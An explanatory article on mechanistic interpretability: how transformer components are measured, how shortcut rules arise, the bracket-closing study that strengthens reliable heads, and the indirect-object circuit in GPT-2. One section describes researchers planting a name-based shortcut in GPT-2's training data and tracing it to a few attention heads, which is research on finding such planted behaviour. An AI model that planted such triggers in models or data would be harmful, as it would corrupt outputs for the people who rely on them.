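# How neural network components that share a job rely on different and sometimes faulty rules

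## What is a component, and what does it mean for one to use a shortcut?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on example data. No programmer writes down the method that the trained network follows, so researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to recover it by examining the network's internal parts. They often find several parts contributing to one behaviour, such as closing a bracket or adding two numbers. Studies of several tasks have found that many of these parts follow rough rules that hold on some inputs and fail on others, sometimes beside a part that works well. How much this finding means depends on what counts as a part, how researchers measure its effect, and the range of inputs over which they judge its rule.

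### How a transformer predicts the next token

Most language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents the computation as a long series of additions.

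The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that is fixed for that token after training. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every later part adds its output. These parts are arranged in layers, each with a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron).

An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes weights, which sum to one, for the current position and each position before it. It then multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix, averages the results using the weights, and adds that average to the residual stream at the current position. An MLP neuron works within a single position. It has two learned vectors, a pattern to match and an output. The more strongly the residual stream matches the pattern, the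 larger the multiple of the output vector that the neuron adds to the stream.

After the last layer, the model takes the residual stream at the final position and multiplies it, number by number, with a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The sum of those products is the token's logit, its score before a function called softmax turns all the scores into probabilities. Since the final residual stream is itself a sum, each logit is a sum as well. For a token w with vector u_w,

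logit(w) = x · u_w + Σ_c (o_c · u_w)

where x is the starting vector of the last token and o_c is the output of component c at the final position. A component is any part that researchers study as one unit, usually an attention head or an MLP neuron. The formula makes it possible to ask what each one adds to the score of each possible answer.

Treating the logit as a sum of shares from each component leaves out one step. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each block and again before the final scoring, in most designs by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. That divisor depends on all the components together, so the logit does not strictly split into separate shares. Ferrando and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to treat the standard deviation as a constant, so that the rest of the step is linear and the sum holds again. This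 works well enough for describing a completed run, but if an experimenter removes a component, the divisor changes, and so do the shares of all the other components.

A network's design doesn't guarantee that a head or a neuron is a natural unit of function. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls heads and neurons "architectural coordinates". They are places where computation happens, and any claim about what they compute is a hypothesis that needs testing.

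### Measuring what one component does

The term o_c · u_w in the formula is the component's direct contribution to the logit of token w. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and one head adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" and 1 to the logit of "Rome". Adding the same amount to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, so only the difference of 2 matters. It multiplies the odds of "Paris" against "Rome" by about seven. Researchers often call measuring contributions this way the logit lens, or direct logit attribution.

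Direct contribution misses any influence that runs through other components. A head may add a vector that favours no particular answer but activates a neuron several layers later. Detecting these effects requires an intervention. The simplest is ablation, which removes a component's effect by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. The average is often safer, because an output of zero may never occur in normal operation. If accuracy on capital cities falls from 90% to 60% when an experimenter ablates a head, the model depended on that head for the task.

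The reverse inference, that a component is unimportant if removing it does little damage, is weaker. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount how Michel and colleagues removed each of the 144 attention heads of BERT, a Google language model, one at a time and found that most made little difference. They point out that two heads that do the same job can each look unimportant in such a test, though removing both does great damage.

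In activation patching, the experimenter replaces a component's output with the output it had on another input. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this by running one model on "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". Copying one MLP block's output from the Paris run into the Rome run changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France", which is evidence that this output carries the information about the country.

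A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers propose as the source of one behaviour. For the Paris sentence, it might consist of an early MLP block that adds the country at the word "Paris" and a later head that moves this information to the final position. To test such a proposal, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that it keeps. If the whole model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the circuit alone answers 81, the circuit is 90% faithful. Kadem and Zheng use the word more broadly, calling any explanation faithful if it correctly predicts what interventions will do. They contrast this with plausibility, which means only that an explanation seems to make sense to a person. Even the narrower test can be hard to interpret, because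 later components may compensate for an intervention.

### When is a rule right?

All of these methods measure how much a component matters, but not whether it does its work correctly. Correctness can only be judged over a stated range of inputs. For example, the rule that a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4 gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099. It fails for 1900 and 2100, because century years must be divisible by 400 to be leap years.

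A sound mechanism is a computation that gives the right answer for every input the task covers. A heuristic is a simple rule that gives the right answer for only some of those inputs. A shortcut is a heuristic that uses a feature that goes along with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. The divide-by-four rule is sound for the narrow range of years, but it is a shortcut for the wide range if the training data came only from the narrow one. Adding two numbers column by column without carrying is also a heuristic, since it works for 23 + 45 but fails for 27 + 45. It is hardly a shortcut, though, because the digits it uses do determine the answer and the rule just handles them incompletely.

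In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) showed why the range matters by training a simple network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data: judging by shape, counting white pixels (the moons were smaller), and looking at position. Testing the network on new pictures with the same layout can't reveal which rule it learned, because all three give the right answer. When the researchers varied the positions, accuracy dropped to the level of guessing, so the network had learned the position rule. They concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". The position rule would be good enough for someone who cared only about pictures with the original layout.

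*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025), a study of how language models close brackets, extends the standard to single components. It counts a component as implementing a sound mechanism if it reliably favours the correct token over its rivals across a wide range of inputs, and as implementing a faulty one otherwise.

This standard needs care because a component can contribute to a task without solving it alone. Suppose that, after "The capital of France is", one head adds 2 to the logit of every capital city and one neuron adds 2 to the logit of every place in France. "Paris" gains 4, while "Rome" and "Lyon" gain 2 each, and the model answers correctly. But the head alone cannot separate Paris from Rome, and the neuron alone cannot separate Paris from Lyon. The head would look useless if it were scored only against other capitals and excellent if it were scored only against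 French towns. Researchers who judge a component therefore need to report which inputs and rival answers they used.

Discussions of this subject often conflate two claims. One, heterogeneity, is that the components contributing to a behaviour follow different rules or differ in reliability. The other is that some of the rules are faulty. Neither claim implies the other. The head and the neuron in the Paris example differ, but neither pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Two heads might also each handle a different half of the inputs perfectly and add nothing on the rest. Alternatively, every component of a network might follow the same bad rule. Heterogeneity can be established by comparing components with one another, but showing that they are faulty requires comparing them with a correct answer over a stated range of inputs.

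### Word overlap, a shortcut of whole models

Most of the older evidence on shortcuts concerns whole models. The best-known case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models relied on word overlap, answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. Given the premise "The judge was paid by the actor", this rule gives the right answer for the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but it also gives "entailment" for "The judge paid the actor", which the premise doesn't imply.

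The training data favored learning the overlap rule. In MNLI, a large standard collection of sentence pairs, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 cases that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it, so a model following it would be right in about nine out of ten of these cases. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contained a negation and the hypothesis did not, so a second crude rule about negation could handle them.

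They then wrote a test set called HANS, in which overlap gives the right answer half the time. After training on MNLI, BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On the overlap cases in HANS, it scored 95% where the premise implied the hypothesis and 16% where it did not, when guessing would have given 50%. It scored 0% on pairs that only swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MNLI, but they made about as many errors where the premise implied the hypothesis as where it did not.

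When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%, so the weakness was not simply a limit of the architecture. But when they left out the passive sentences in which overlap gives the right answer, BERT got all of those wrong, probably because it had seen so many passives in which overlap gives the wrong answer.

Later models have done better, but unevenly. In the tests of *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), GPT-4 scored 100% on the overlap cases that BERT had failed. It scored 73.5% on cases where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise but does not follow from it ("The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced"). For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports scores of 98.9% on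 the HANS cases where the premise entails the hypothesis and 42.3% on those where it does not.

A model does not necessarily use every regularity in its data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this for ten surface patterns associated with particular labels in MNLI, several of them forms of word overlap. They had a language model edit each pattern out of a sample of sentence pairs while preserving the relation between the two sentences, then measured how much the classifier's probabilities changed. BERT depended on nine of the patterns, and RoBERTa, a close relative with more extensive training, depended on six. Neither model depended on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it had an odds ratio of 10 in the data.

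All of this evidence comes from inputs and outputs, and it is consistent with more than one explanation of what happens inside the model. BERT's 0% on swapped subjects and objects could mean that none of its components tracked who did what to whom, or that some did but others that responded to overlap outweighed them. McCoy and colleagues thought BERT probably had the relevant information, because the same pretrained model did well on a grammatical task that requires telling subjects from objects. Behavioural tests cannot settle which explanation is right. A perfect score would not show that every component is sound either, since other components can outweigh a faulty one.

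### A shortcut in a few attention heads

Finding a shortcut inside a model requires the interventions described above. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted one in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained it to label film reviews as positive or negative, after inserting one actor's name into some of the positive training reviews and another's into some of the negative ones. Reviews with a planted name made up only 0.3% of the training set, but they caused accuracy on positive reviews to fall from 84% to 54% when those reviews contained the name planted in the negative ones.

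The researchers then used a form of activation patching to trace the effect from the first MLP block, at the position of the actor's name, to a few attention heads in the late layers, chiefly head 2 of layer 11. These heads attended more to the actor's name than to a random name, and their direct contributions favoured the label associated with the actor. To test this circuit, Eshuijs and colleagues patched only its activations from runs with the "negative" actor into runs with a random name. The patch reproduced 57% of the loss of accuracy on positive reviews and 69% of the gain on negative ones, so a good part of the effect must have taken other routes.

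Misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 30 percentage points, and ablating the late heads reduced that drop to 6. The ablation changed accuracy on reviews with their original actors by less than one point. GPT-2 could evidently still classify ordinary reviews without these heads, so the shortcut was a faulty rule used by a few components, not by the model as a whole.

The result comes from a small model and a shortcut that the experimenters chose because it was easy to follow. An actor's name occupies a few neighbouring tokens, so a single head can pick it out. Word overlap, which is a relation between two whole sentences, may well depend on many more components.

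## Do the components that close brackets all use the same method?

Eshuijs and colleagues looked for a shortcut they had planted, while Rai and colleagues looked for faulty rules that ordinary training had left behind. Rai and colleagues chose the task of closing the brackets at the end of a line of code because models that write whole programs still sometimes get it wrong, though any beginner in programming can do it. They found many heads and neurons that favour some number of closing brackets, but most of these favour the right number on only one kind of prompt.

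The study covered seven models: the four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights; Pythia-6.9b, from the research group EleutherAI; Meta's Llama2-7b; and CodeLlama-7b, which Meta made by training Llama2-7b further on code.

### The prompts

Each prompt consists of a comment and an unfinished line of Python, for example "#print the string 691" and then "print(str(691". The model has to continue with "))". All seven models have single tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so the right continuation is always one token, and a model that starts with a shorter one hardly ever recovers. Rai and colleagues made four sub-tasks, calling for one to four brackets, by nesting more calls to the function "str". Within a sub-task, only the three-digit number changes. (The template they print for four brackets has only three open ones. This must be a misprint, since Pythia-6.9b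 scored 100% on the three-bracket prompts and 83% on the four-bracket ones, which would be impossible if the prompts were the same.)

Every model got at least 99% of the one- and two-bracket prompts right. Prompts with more brackets were harder, even for larger models. On three brackets, GPT-2 Small scored 49%, while GPT-2 XL, which is about twelve times larger, scored 0%. All four GPT-2 models scored 0% on four brackets.

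### Scoring a component

The study scores each component by its direct contribution, o_c · u_w, to each of the four closing tokens at the end of the prompt. A component counts as correct on a prompt if

o_c · u_right ≥ max(o_c · u_wrong),

where the maximum runs over the three other closing tokens. Repeating this for 350 prompts gives the component an accuracy on each sub-task, and 70% is the pass mark. Rai and colleagues treat a component as implementing a sound mechanism if it passes on more than one sub-task.

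The second sub-task matters because passing on only one is no evidence that a component responds to the brackets. A head that favoured ")" after every prompt would score 100% on the one-bracket prompts and 0% on the rest. To pass on two sub-tasks, a component must change its output with the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy, three brackets | Accuracy, four brackets | Heads | Pass on one sub-task | Pass on two | Pass on three | Pass on four |
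|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 144 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 384 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 720 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 1,200 | 38 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% | 1,024 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% | 1,024 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% | 1,024 | 23 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Of CodeLlama-7b's 1,024 attention heads, 27 pass on one sub-task, 6 on two and 1 on all four. Across the seven models, 145 heads pass on exactly one sub-task and 24 on more than one. MLP neurons that pass are even more likely to do so on only one sub-task. In CodeLlama-7b, 852 neurons pass on one, 6 on two and none on three or four.

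L30H0 (head 0 of layer 30) is the head that passes every sub-task. Its accuracy is close to 100% on each, while the full model averages 96%. This comparison favors the head, because it is scored on a choice among only four tokens and the model on a choice from its whole vocabulary. Limiting the options can raise accuracy a lot. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested the smaller model Pythia-1B on long strings made of four types of bracket. The right closing bracket ranked first among the four closing brackets at 86% of positions, but it was the model's top choice overall at only about 60%. Most of the errors were opening brackets, which would usually have been legal.

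GPT-2 XL provides better evidence that a model can fail despite having good components. It never closed three brackets correctly, even though one of its heads, L30H16, passes on the one-, two- and three-bracket prompts, and two other heads pass on the two- and three-bracket prompts.

### Components that favour several answers at once

Accuracy in this sense only asks which of the four tokens a component favours most. A component might favour the right token by a hair while raising the wrong ones almost as much. Rai and colleagues therefore used a second test, in which a component promotes a token t if

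o_c · u_t ≥ 0.5 × max(o_c · u_w),

where the maximum now runs over the whole vocabulary. A component can promote several tokens at once by this test, or none of the four.

The researchers summarised the results with two standard measures: recall, which is how often a component promotes a token when that token is right, and precision, which is the share of its promotions of that token that are right. For each sub-task, half of the test prompts called for the token being tested and half for one of the others, so a component that always promoted ")" would have 100% recall and 50% precision for that token. Most components were low on both measures. A few had high recall, but none had high precision. The components that promote the right token also promote wrong ones, though usually by less, which the researchers call noisy promotion.

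Neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama-7b shows how this happens. Its output vector has ")))" and "))))" among its 50 highest-scoring tokens and ")" among its ten lowest. On one-bracket prompts, the coefficient that multiplies this vector averages −1.04, which reverses the ranking, so the neuron raises the score of ")". On four-bracket prompts, the coefficient averages 1.29 and the neuron raises the score of "))))", but it can't do so without also raising the score of ")))".

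The same reasoning applies to every neuron. A neuron's output vector ranks the vocabulary in a fixed order, and the sign of its coefficient can only keep or reverse that order, so at most two of the four closing tokens can ever rank first. A head is less constrained because it mixes vectors from several positions, and the mixture can change with the prompt.

### How faulty parts can outvote a sound one

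A model's answer depends on the sum of all these contributions. In an invented example, a prompt needs four closing brackets. One sound head adds 3 to the logit of "))))", and four faulty heads each add 1 to the logit of ")))". The model chooses ")))" because its total is 4, even though the sound head contributes more than any single faulty head. Multiplying the sound head's output by 1.5 raises its contribution to 4.5, so the model chooses the right token.

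Noisy promotion makes the repair harder. Suppose the sound head also adds 1 to ")))", so that the wrong token leads by 5 to 3. Multiplying the head's output by 1.5 gives the right token 4.5 and the wrong one 5.5, and doubling it produces a tie at 6. The repair needs either a larger multiplier or a second head that raises the right token more than the wrong one.

Rai and colleagues propose that real bracket errors arise in this way. In their account, the models contain mechanisms that find the right number of brackets, but a larger set of unreliable ones outweighs them. If so, strengthening the reliable components should be enough to correct the errors without further training.

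### Strengthening the reliable heads

The researchers test this prediction with RASTEER, short for ranking and steering. It ranks components by the number of sub-tasks they pass and breaks ties by F1, a score that combines precision and recall. It then multiplies the output of the top components by a single factor between 1.1 and 2, which the researchers chose using a separate set of prompts. It scales the same heads by the same factor at every token and on every prompt, since in practice nobody would know in advance how many brackets a line would need.

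In GPT-2 XL, strengthening five heads raised accuracy on three brackets from 0% to 100%, and strengthening ten raised accuracy on four brackets from 0% to about 100%. With sixty heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% on every sub-task, except GPT-2 Small on four brackets. Strengthening MLP neurons did much less. For example, strengthening sixty of them did not change GPT-2 XL's accuracy on three brackets.

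The same setting worked for all four numbers of brackets, whereas a constant push towards "))))" would have corrected the four-bracket prompts and made the one-bracket ones wrong. So the selected heads, taken together, must already have distinguished the four cases. This is good evidence that the information needed to close the brackets correctly was present in GPT-2 XL but not used.

The evidence that sound heads provided the correction is weaker. Rai and colleagues strengthened ten heads, but only four heads in GPT-2 XL pass on more than one sub-task, so at least six of the ten don't meet the paper's own definition of sound. They also strengthened the components they ranked as reliable without removing the ones they ranked as faulty. If removing the faulty ones had corrected the errors, that would have been more direct evidence of what caused them. Strengthening a head also changes the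 input to every later layer, so some of the improvement may have come indirectly. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that treating the logit as a simple sum may miss components that suppress noise.

A comparison with activation patching suggests considerable redundancy among the heads. The researchers also ranked heads by how much patching them hurt performance, then strengthened the top ones. This worked about as well as RASTEER in models with more than a billion weights, often with different heads. In Pythia-6.9b, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%. Finding a set of heads that corrects the model's errors therefore doesn't show that it is the only such set.

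In the smaller models, strengthening the heads chosen by patching helped little, and some of them lowered accuracy. Strengthening ten heads chosen by RASTEER raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on four brackets to about 100%, but also strengthening five heads from the patching list cut it to 4%. Those five act at earlier tokens, so they can't affect the answer directly. Evidently, strengthening a head can reduce accuracy on a task even when the model needs that head for the task.

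The circuits found by patching also vary greatly in size with the depth of nesting, which would be surprising if one procedure for counting brackets handled every depth. With every MLP block left in place, a faithful circuit for GPT-2 Small needed only one head at one token position on one-bracket prompts, but 1,264 combinations of head and position on three-bracket prompts. In CodeLlama-7b, the numbers for one to four brackets were 31, 23, 5 and 152.

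The theory does not easily account for GPT-2 Small, where strengthening the heads failed to fix performance on four brackets. Rai and colleagues considered two possible explanations. GPT-2 Small has only one head that passes on the four-bracket prompts, but so does GPT-2 Medium, where the method succeeded. The best sixty heads in each model also have similar F1 scores. Rai and colleagues leave the failure unexplained, so neither the number of accurate heads nor the amount of noisy promotion is enough to predict whether strengthening heads will correct a model's errors.

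### Side effects, and a test on arithmetic

To check whether the bracket fix damaged the models' other abilities, the researchers strengthened twenty heads and tested the models on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. CodeLlama-7b fell from 30.48% to 29.87%, which is one problem fewer, and Pythia-6.9b rose from 10.36% to 10.97%, which is one problem more. Llama2-7b improved from 11.58% to 17.07%, or nine problems. With up to sixty heads strengthened, CodeLlama-7b and Pythia-6.9b lost between 1 and 1.5 percentage points. Strengthening a small number of heads was evidently not destructive, though differences of a few problems are weak evidence on a benchmark this small.

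On arithmetic problems with two numbers, the gains were smaller and uneven. Strengthening thirty heads raised Pythia-6.9b's accuracy from 14.41% to 34.66% on multiplication and from 25.41% to 31.66% on addition. Llama3-8b gained six percentage points on multiplication and about a tenth of a point on subtraction. GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on both addition and subtraction. Strengthening heads can help only if they already favour the correct answer, and for many of these problems there may have been no such heads.

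### Is the best head itself using a shortcut?

All the scoring uses one template, so a component that passes all four sub-tasks has in effect handled four lines of code with different numbers filled in. That is limited evidence that its rule is sound, and L30H0, the best head in the study, shows why this matters.

According to Rai and colleagues, this head attends mainly to the first function name whose bracket is still open. In these prompts that name is always "print", which carries no information about how many brackets to close. Each position in these models can draw only on the text up to that point, and for any given number the text up to "print" is identical in all four sub-tasks, so the head copies the same vector from that position in each. Attending to "print" more or less strongly changes the size of this contribution but not which closing token it favours. The head's shift from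 favouring "))" to favouring ")))" must therefore come from the other positions it attends to, or from a change in how its attention is divided between them and "print".

Those positions might supply a count of the brackets still open. They might instead supply the number of times "str" has occurred or the length of the line, since both increase with the number of brackets in this template. A line such as "print(str(45), str(691" would help separate these possibilities, because it needs two closing brackets but contains "str" twice, like the prompts that need three. A head that counted opening brackets without subtracting the closed ones would also fail on it. None of the scoring prompts contains a bracket that has already been closed, so L30H0 could be following any of these rules.

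The study also never varied the comment at the start of every prompt. This comment may affect the results, since in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) a misleading comment led a bracket-counting model to close two brackets when it should have closed one.

In Llama2-7b, the model from which Meta made CodeLlama-7b, L30H0 passes only on the two- and three-bracket prompts. Further training on code seems to have widened the range over which the head's rule works. The head may have learned a general rule, or a rough rule may now work for up to four brackets.

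The label "sound" is generous for the other heads. A head that closes one or two brackets correctly but fails on three and four is labeled sound, though strictly it is using a heuristic. Only one of the 5,520 heads in the seven models succeeds on all the prompts, even though the set is small. The label "faulty" may also be too harsh. A head that always adds 1 to "))))" looks useless on its own, but it could be offsetting another that always adds 1 to ")". The study therefore provides strong evidence that the components differ, but weaker evidence that they divide into sound mechanisms and faulty ones.

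### Brackets in other models

Even when the correct rule is known exactly, a head's attention can look like part of the correct algorithm while its effect works against it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined small transformers that classify strings of brackets as balanced or not. As *Patterning* (2026) explains, the training strings were either correctly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two totals. The two rules give different answers only on strings such as "))((", which have equal totals but are not correctly nested. Models with heads whose attention follows the nesting tended to apply the nesting rule to new strings. Ablating some of these heads made the models follow the rule less, but ablating others made them follow it more.

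Model size and chance can also affect whether a model relies on one head or several to close brackets. *SMolLM* (2026) describes tiny models that write molecules as strings of text, in which brackets mark the branches. In the larger of two models, ablating one head raised the rate of bracket errors by 23 percentage points without affecting other kinds of error. In the smaller model, no single head had an effect of more than 3 points in one training run, and a different head mattered most when the researchers repeated the training from a different random start.

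*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) split a language model's weight matrices into small pieces and found 158 that led the model to close an angle bracket after "< u , v". Some favoured closing brackets and similar marks in general, and others favoured closing angle brackets in particular. The general pieces raise wrong tokens along with the right one, much as L19N11 does. The pieces differed greatly in importance, and ablating the top two cut the probability of the right answer from 0.547 to 0.046. This result comes from one prompt and doesn't show whether any of the pieces would cause errors on other prompts.

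The circuit that Ji and colleagues mapped in Pythia-1B suggests that components might also differ because they do different parts of the job. The model had to pick the right type of closing bracket in strings with up to 16 levels of nesting, and the circuit consists of 26 heads and MLP blocks that work in five stages. The earliest encode each token, the next keep track of which brackets are open, later heads read off the type that has to be closed, an MLP block turns this into a closing bracket, and the last few blocks adjust the prediction. To test the second stage, Ji and colleagues removed the part of its output that represents the open brackets. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left it at about 60%.

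Most of the components in Ji and colleagues' circuit would do badly on Rai and colleagues' test, because a head that tracks open brackets for later layers doesn't have to favour any closing token itself. These components differ because they do different parts of the job. Both findings could be true, since Rai and colleagues looked only at direct contributions to the answer, and several components at the end of an orderly sequence could contribute directly to the answer and still vary in reliability. But Ji and colleagues didn't score each component for correctness, and they mapped the circuit on artificial strings of brackets, not on code.

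There is little evidence on newer models. Rai and colleagues tested brackets only on models released in 2023 or earlier. Two members of the same group have since studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in Yan and Yao (2026), *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, but they looked at security flaws in code and did not repeat the bracket experiment. They found that two ways of ranking heads gave almost unrelated results, with correlations between -0.072 and 0.072. One method ranked heads by how well each head's output distinguished safe code from vulnerable code, and the other by how much ablating the head changed the model's preference between the two.

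Much larger models still make bracket errors. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) asked GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, whether strings of round brackets were balanced. It judged every string of up to ten characters correctly, but then called an 11-character string balanced, although no string of odd length can be. Judging a finished string is a different task from closing an open one, and the test showed only the model's answers, not how its components produced them. The error could come from other components outweighing reliable ones, as in GPT-2 XL, or from the lack of any component that keeps an exact count beyond ten.

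## Do attention heads given the same name do the same thing?

The bracket study scored heads individually by which closing token they favoured. Researchers more often group heads by the job they seem to do and give each group a name, such as "name mover" or "induction head". Explanations built this way treat the heads in a group as interchangeable, but closer tests have found that they often differ, for at least three reasons. A head may be faulty, meaning it pushes the model towards a wrong answer on some inputs. Heads may each handle a different part of the job. Or they may be redundant, so that the model can lose one and still answer correctly.

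### How GPT-2 Small picks a name

One of the most closely studied circuits in a language model chooses between two names. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how GPT-2 Small continues sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

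Three steps are enough to solve the task: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out these steps.

The process starts at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend from there to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads produce the same kind of signal less directly. In general, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token after it. It can do this because previous token heads have copied information about each token to the next position.

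At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and pick up this signal. Their output makes the name mover heads attend less to "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it, which raises its logit.

The researchers tested this account with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a component's output only along chosen connections. When they patched the connections from the four S-inhibition heads to the name movers, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". To check that name movers copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers also calculated what each head would add to the logits if it attended to a single name. For name movers, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

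### Heads that step in and heads that push back

Three heads do most of the name moving. When Wang and colleagues removed all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They called eight of these backup name movers.

This label covers several kinds of behaviour. Before the removal, four of the eight heads acted much like name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, so they did little to separate the right name from the wrong one. One attended more to the first "John" and copied it, and one attended to the second "John". According to the paper's main text, this last head copies "John", but according to the appendix, it lowers the score of "John". The researchers chose the eight by the size of their effect after the name movers were removed, so the heads need not share a method.

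The backup heads are redundant as a group, since the intact model can do without any one of them. But the head that copies the first "John" is also faulty on this task, because it favours the wrong name. Wang and colleagues suggest that the backups may result from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

Two other heads, the negative name movers, attend to the same names as the name movers but lower the logit of the name they attend to. They would count as faulty by the bracket study's standard, because on average they favour the wrong name. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would limit the penalty in training when its answer is wrong. If so, the negative heads moderate the answer that the name movers produce, and a test that measures only which answer a head favours can't distinguish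 this role from a fault.

### A rule that fails when both names occur twice

Discarding the repeated name works on all 15 templates because only the wrong name occurs twice. The rule doesn't depend on who gives the drink to whom. Wang and colleagues exploited this by adding a sentence that repeats the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. The answer is still "Mary", but the model ranked the wrong name above the right one on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause.

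The rule is therefore a shortcut, if the repeated name is usually the wrong one in GPT-2's training text as well. The fault belongs to the circuit as a whole, because the answer can be wrong even when every class of heads does its own job perfectly. "Mary" occurs twice in the new prompts, so the duplicate token heads correctly signal it, and the S-inhibition heads steer attention away from the repeated name as usual.

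The account also leaves much unexplained on the original sentences. The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference when Wang and colleagues ablated all the other heads. But a complete account should also predict the effect of removing some of the circuit's own heads. To test this, they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the results. The results agreed closely for random selections of heads, but when they searched for bad cases, they found selections where the gap was as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original effect.

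The researchers acknowledged other doubts. Every main class contains several heads that appear to do the same thing. The logit difference also varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of about 40%, and they had no good explanation for this. They thought it likely that different templates use slightly different circuits. One of them later tested the account with causal scrubbing, a stricter method that replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this should make no difference. The model kept 50% of its logit difference in one version of the test and 22% in a version that allowed fewer connections, and both results varied widely between sentences.

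### Heads that behave alike until the prompt changes

When both names were repeated, GPT-2 Small still chose the right one about three times out of four, although a strict version of the rule would have left it with no name to output. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tried to explain this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used one set of prompts in which a remark such as "Mary was happy" comes just before John gives the drink, and another in which the right name occurs three times. The table shows the average logit difference in favour of the right name.

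| Times the right name occurs | Full model | Original circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

On the new prompts, the circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to their test, in which they ablated every connection outside the circuit. On the original sentences, only the second "John" matters for detecting repetition, so the circuit includes connections to the duplicate token heads only from that position. On the new prompts, the ablation therefore cut off the second "Mary". The circuit could detect only the repetition of "John", so it always suppressed "John", the incorrect answer.

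The full model detects both repetitions. When Nainani and colleagues searched for its circuit again on the new prompts, they found the same 26 heads. They only had to add connections from the extra mentions of "Mary" to the original 110, ten for one extra mention and twenty for two. These circuits kept more than three quarters of the model's logit difference. GPT-2 Small evidently uses the same heads for the new prompts, but the heads receive two competing signals.

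The heads respond differently to this competition, even within a class. The next table shows which name's repetition each head follows in the full model when both names occur twice. Following "John" helps the model because that is the name to suppress.

| Class | Mostly "John" | Both about equally | Mostly "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | none | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | none |
| Induction heads | L6H9 | L5H5, L5H9 | L5H8 |
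| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H10 | L8H6 | none |

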